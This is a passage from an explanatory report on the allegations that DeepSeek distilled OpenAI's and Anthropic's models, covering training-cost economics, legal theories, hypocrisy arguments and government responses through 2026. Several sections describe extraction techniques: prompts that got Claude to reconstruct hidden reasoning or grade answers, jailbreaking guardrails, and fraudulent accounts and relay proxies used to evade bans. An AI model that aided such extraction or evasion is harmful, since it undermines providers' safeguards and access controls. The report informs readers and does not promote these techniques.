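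The architecture does not fully explain why V3 performs so well with so few active parameters. Epoch AI noted that the smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computation to train as V3 and was clearly worse. Epoch attributed the difference mainly to better algorithms, but thought DeepSeek might also have had better data. Text from OpenAI's models could have been part of that data.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that there was little to explain. In the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he took DeepSeek's figure at face value and expressly took no position on distillation. He compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the previous year that had cost "a few $10M's" to train. His argument had three steps:

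- The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less.
- V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount that Amodei generously put at a factor of two in training cost.
- V3 could therefore have cost about eight times less than Sonnet without beating the trend.

Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". By his reasoning, $5.6 million would be exactly on trend if Sonnet had cost about $45 million. He did not give Sonnet's exact cost, and the fourfold rate was his own guess, so readers cannot check the result closely. He also had an interest in the result, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, which DeepSeek's success seemed to undermine.

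Still, he called V3's efficiency improvements "genuine and impressive". Patel and colleagues agreed that falling costs were normal, but stressed that DeepSeek was the first to reach this combination of cost and capability.

### What a teacher could have saved

At a Senate hearing on 29 January, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said DeepSeek had built its models "dirt cheap" using what it had "taken from us, stolen from us, or leveraged from us", according to the transcript accompanying Al Arabiya English's *DeepSeek leveraged US chips, 'stolen' technology*. But the examples Asia Times reported him giving were Nvidia's chips and Meta's open platform, not OpenAI's outputs. In an April 2026 memo, the White House official Michael Kratsios argued more generally that distillation lets foreign companies release seemingly comparable products at a fraction of the cost, ASIS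 International reported.

A hypothetical bill shows where the savings would lie. Suppose a developer buys 800,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each through an API, at $10 per million tokens. That is 800 million tokens, which cost $8,000. With OpenAI's o1, which cost $60 per million tokens when R1 came out, according to Epoch AI, the bill would be $48,000. R1's real fine-tuning set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. DeepSeek says that it made this set with its own models, but buying the same amount of text would have cost about $43,000 at the lower price and $259,000 at the higher one. (These sums leave out the charge for the questions and for o1's hidden reasoning.)

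Fine-tuning data is therefore cheap to buy, but buying it would hardly have changed the published total. All of V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning accounts for $10,000 of the $5.576 million, or 0.2%. Pre-training accounts for nearly all the rest, and buying its 14.8 trillion tokens from an API at $10 per million would have cost $148 million.

The savings from distillation would mostly be in work that DeepSeek's cost table excludes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a practitioner at the AI company Zyphra, describes distillation as "vastly cheaper" than hiring people to write training data, for much of the same quality. A developer can also generate such data on its own chips, but this can take a lot of computing. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, wrote that his team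 had used millions of GPU-hours to produce the model's synthetic data, which is comparable to V3's whole training run. A company that gets its data from a rival's API avoids this work, and a table of final training costs would include neither the work nor the API bill.

The $5.6 million would also exclude the cost of developing the teacher model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, according to the estimate Denain and Wu used. Companies don't normally count a supplier's research as their own cost, so leaving it out would not be an accounting error. But it matters for the conclusion investors drew in January 2025, that leading AI models no longer required huge budgets. If V3 depended on OpenAI's outputs, its low training cost shows that a company can follow the leaders cheaply, but not that it could take the lead on a similar budget. Followers have some of this advantage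 even without distillation, since they can read published research and know which goals are achievable.

Researchers have only rough estimates of how much computing developers save by training on another model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) called the evidence "patchy" and tentatively concluded that distillation could reduce the computing needed for broad capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Part of the evidence was Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used other improvements too, so distillation can account for at most part of that gain. When Qwen models were trained on R1's outputs, the apparent savings were severalfold on a test of graduate-level science but far larger on mathematics.

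If distillation cut V3's training cost by two-thirds, an equally good model trained without a teacher would have cost about $17 million. There is no direct evidence of a saving that large. V3 didn't save money by training on less text, since the Swiss model Apertus-70B also trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

There is also a limit to how much distillation could save on reasoning models. Lambert pointed out that most of the computing in reinforcement learning is used to generate the model's own attempts. Training on another company's answers can give the model a better starting point, but it can't replace those attempts. DeepSeek spent $202,000 on this kind of training for R1-Zero.

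## Would it have been unlawful, and how did OpenAI and governments respond?

If DeepSeek collected outputs through OpenAI's API and trained R1 on them, it probably broke OpenAI's terms of service. Other legal claims would have been harder to win. American copyright law mostly doesn't protect text written by a machine, and several legal commentators doubt that a chatbot's answers can be trade secrets. Computer-misuse law might apply if DeepSeek employees used false identities to get past OpenAI's restrictions. No court has ruled on these questions, because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have sued DeepSeek. OpenAI closed accounts and complained to the US government, whose officials made increasingly serious accusations in 2026. By late November, though, the government had apparently not punished DeepSeek for distillation.

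### Could OpenAI have won in court?

No American law forbids distillation itself. The outcome of a case would depend on how the developer got access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes governed that access, according to *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a paper from the National University of Singapore.

Breach of contract is OpenAI's most straightforward claim. Its customers agree not to use its output to develop competing models, and R1 competes directly with o1. But OpenAI would have to prove that DeepSeek had accepted the terms. Terry Taorui Guan, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, points out in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that a contract generally binds only the parties to it. If a reseller opened the account, DeepSeek may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI would also need to show who acted, under which account,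 with what intent, and what measurable harm resulted (Monash Lens, *AI distillation and the law*). The harm would be especially hard to measure because nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much OpenAI's outputs contributed to R1, if at all.

OpenAI would have a weak copyright claim. Its terms give customers whatever rights exist in the output, so OpenAI would usually have nothing to enforce, and often no rights exist at all. On 29 January 2025, the day OpenAI told the Financial Times about its evidence, the US Copyright Office published a report on AI-generated work. According to the law firm Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the office concluded that prompts alone generally don't involve enough human contribution for the output to be copyrighted. The office also rejected arguments that the law had to change because foreign companies were distilling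 American models.

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. OpenAI sells its models' answers to anyone with an account, so Cyberjustice Laboratory's *The Legal Controversy Around AI Knowledge Distillation* doubts that what DeepSeek allegedly learned from them would qualify. Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering (buying a product and working out how it was made). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded that distillation as the AI companies describe it is "very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim".

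Some lawyers see a better argument, which is that the secret could be everything the model has learned. OpenAI never released this, and customers can reach it only by asking questions. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* notes that extracting it looks less like taking apart a product one has bought. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* goes further, arguing that the reverse-engineering defence protects someone who owns a product outright, not a customer who accepted conditions and then broke them. If so, fake accounts and disguised queries could be "improper means" of acquiring a secret.

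The trade-secret argument best fits OpenAI's 2025 statement to Congress that DeepSeek employees got around its guardrails to extract reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so it could at least say it had tried to keep them secret. Courts have given little guidance so far. One recent trade-secret lawsuit over jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) settled before a judge ruled on the merits, according to IIPLA's *Policy experts urge measured response to Chinese AI model distillation practices*.

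The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-misuse law, covers unauthorised access and allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Ordinary breaches of a website's terms don't generally violate it, but LawAI thought that using false identities, misrepresented credentials or other ways around access limits might. An employee who broke the rule on competing models while using an account in their own name would probably not have violated the Act, but one who used an alias to return after OpenAI had blocked them would be at greater legal risk. The public allegations include both aliases and blocked accounts, but nobody has published records showing that the same people were involved in both.

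OpenAI decided not to test these claims in court. On 3 February 2025, less than a week after the company's first statements, its chief executive Sam Altman told reporters in Tokyo, "No, we have no plans to sue DeepSeek right now." He said OpenAI would keep building great products instead, according to *OpenAI's Altman says 'no plans' to sue China's DeepSeek* (2025), an Agence France-Presse story in The Peninsula. "Right now" left room for a later lawsuit, but none has been reported.

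Altman did not discuss the legal merits, but suing would have had drawbacks. OpenAI would probably have had to show DeepSeek's lawyers the account records it has kept private, and it might have struggled to collect damages from a company based in China. It would also have been objecting to DeepSeek's training on OpenAI's text while in court defending its own training on other people's text.

### Was OpenAI being hypocritical?

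Many people found OpenAI's complaint funny. 404 Media printed several lines of laughter and called it "incredibly ironic" that a company built on data taken without authorisation was objecting to the same treatment.

OpenAI trained its models on enormous amounts of writing without asking the authors or paying most of them. When The New York Times and groups of authors sued, OpenAI answered that training was fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Yet its own terms forbid competitors to train on its models' output, so OpenAI was denying others a right it claimed for itself. The authors arguably have a stronger claim than OpenAI, because copyright protects novels and newspaper articles but mostly doesn't protect ChatGPT's answers.

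OpenAI's lobbying strengthened the charge. Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that in March 2025, about six weeks after complaining about DeepSeek, the company cited competition with China in arguing for relief from copyright rules.

The usual reply to the charge of hypocrisy against OpenAI is that DeepSeek, if the allegations are true, broke its agreement with OpenAI. API customers accept OpenAI's terms in exchange for access. A novelist whose book ends up in a training set has no agreement with OpenAI, so that dispute is about what copyright law permits, which courts have not settled. Someone can consistently believe that training on published text is fair and that companies should keep their contracts. Using false names to get around a ban is also worse than reading a public web page.

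This reply works against an account holder who accepted the terms, but not against someone who collected ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online. DeepSeek says it picked up OpenAI's outputs only in this way, from ordinary web pages, which would put it in much the same position as OpenAI. 404 Media wrote that OpenAI had itself, in some cases, violated the terms of service of those it took data from. If so, OpenAI can't claim that it respects contracts and DeepSeek doesn't. A broken contract also doesn't justify the word "theft", which American politicians have used freely. It is hard to see why learning from a chatbot without permission would be stealing if learning from a newspaper without permission isn't.

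Hypocrisy also has no bearing on the facts. OpenAI could be inconsistent and still be right about what DeepSeek did.

### OpenAI's countermeasures and Anthropic's figures

OpenAI could enforce its terms without going to court by refusing to serve customers it suspected of breaking them. It had blocked accounts in 2024, and in April 2025 it began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models through the API. OpenAI also lobbied the White House, warning in a March 2025 submission that DeepSeek showed America's lead in AI was narrowing.

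In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that Chinese users still reached American models through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries despite tighter restrictions, according to ASIS International. Much of this traffic ran through free "relay" software that intercepts and reroutes API requests. Programmers had copied and modified two of the software's public code repositories about 11,000 times. Vendors on the Chinese shopping site Taobao openly sold access to American chatbots, and top listings showed 50,000 transactions.

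The most detailed public accusation against DeepSeek came from Anthropic. On 23 February 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo to Congress, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as the companies behind the 16 million exchanges it had traced to fraudulent accounts. Their shares were very unequal:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
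|---|---:|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, tool use, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and politically safe answers |

DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the total. That could still be useful, since R1's fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples. Anthropic said DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce training data even if Claude's real reasoning stayed hidden. It said other prompts had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. This makes OpenAI's similar accusation more plausible.

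Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, using details attached to their requests. It also pointed to shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. This is more than OpenAI has disclosed, but outsiders can't examine the records. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's queries, so they may have come long after R1's release. It also used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

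### Washington's response

On 23 April 2026 the US government backed such claims in a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and "explore" ways of holding the offenders accountable. Writers at Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese companies. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

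Congress was considering something stronger. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. As Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains, the bill would work in stages:

- The government would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible for "model extraction attacks" and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts.
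- It would publish a list of the attackers.
- Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American companies' exports to the organisations named on it.
- The president could also freeze the attackers' assets, but would not have to.

The article supported tough measures but acknowledged that the public record did not yet show how much any particular Chinese company's models depended on distillation. It supported the bill partly because the required assessments might provide that evidence.

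The administration was reluctant to punish DeepSeek. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that the administration nearly added the company to the Entity List for those contributions, but held back to avoid inflaming tensions around a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Distillation was not the main reason for the proposed listing. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

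On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation since 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, and said the companies' methods violated "U.S. AI companies' terms of use" (quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). They recommended better detection, more intelligence sharing between companies, and changes to how models respond to suspected distillers.

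*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies also criticized DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure, saying that it excluded data acquired through malicious distillation. The figure leaves out the cost of any training data, so the agencies' criticism doesn't show that DeepSeek used distilled data for V3.

The agencies said DeepSeek had used American models to generate synthetic training data for R1, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's denial in *Nature*. But the article lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and another model, "R3". The list includes Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, about six months after R1 came out. It must therefore cover later work, and it doesn't show which of the models, if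 any, contributed to the original R1.

### China's reply

The Chinese embassy had dismissed the April memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The day after the September advisory, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson said that treating it as an attack showed "a clear double standard" and that China would take countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported these remarks and complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

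The ministry was right that the technique is common, as the American agencies acknowledged. But the agencies had accused the companies of using fraudulent accounts and disguised traffic to get outputs they weren't entitled to, and the ministry's reported reply doesn't address that accusation.

The charge of a double standard has some merit. In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese models, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported. By then, prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026). American companies therefore benefit from Chinese work, but building on a model released for that purpose isn't equivalent to evading a ban. The parallel would be closer if Beijing showed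 that American companies had broken a Chinese company's terms.

### Accusations and restrictions in autumn 2026

On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of using wide-scale distillation to improve its models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Four weeks later, The Information, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train two models released that month, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reuters summarised the report in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026).

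Accusations about what DeepSeek did in 2025 and 2026 do not by themselves show what it trained R1 on. GPT-6 Astra did not exist when DeepSeek built R1, and the company may have changed its methods as its rivals' models improved.

American companies meanwhile made distillation harder. In October, Anthropic introduced a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou also noted that the US government had not yet put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation.

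New laws came more slowly. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported that members of both parties proposed a bill in October that would have the government's standards agency write guidance on distillation attacks. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the Model Theft Act and impose Entity List sanctions.

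The strongest new restriction is a Commerce Department rule, in effect since 19 November, that requires licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.
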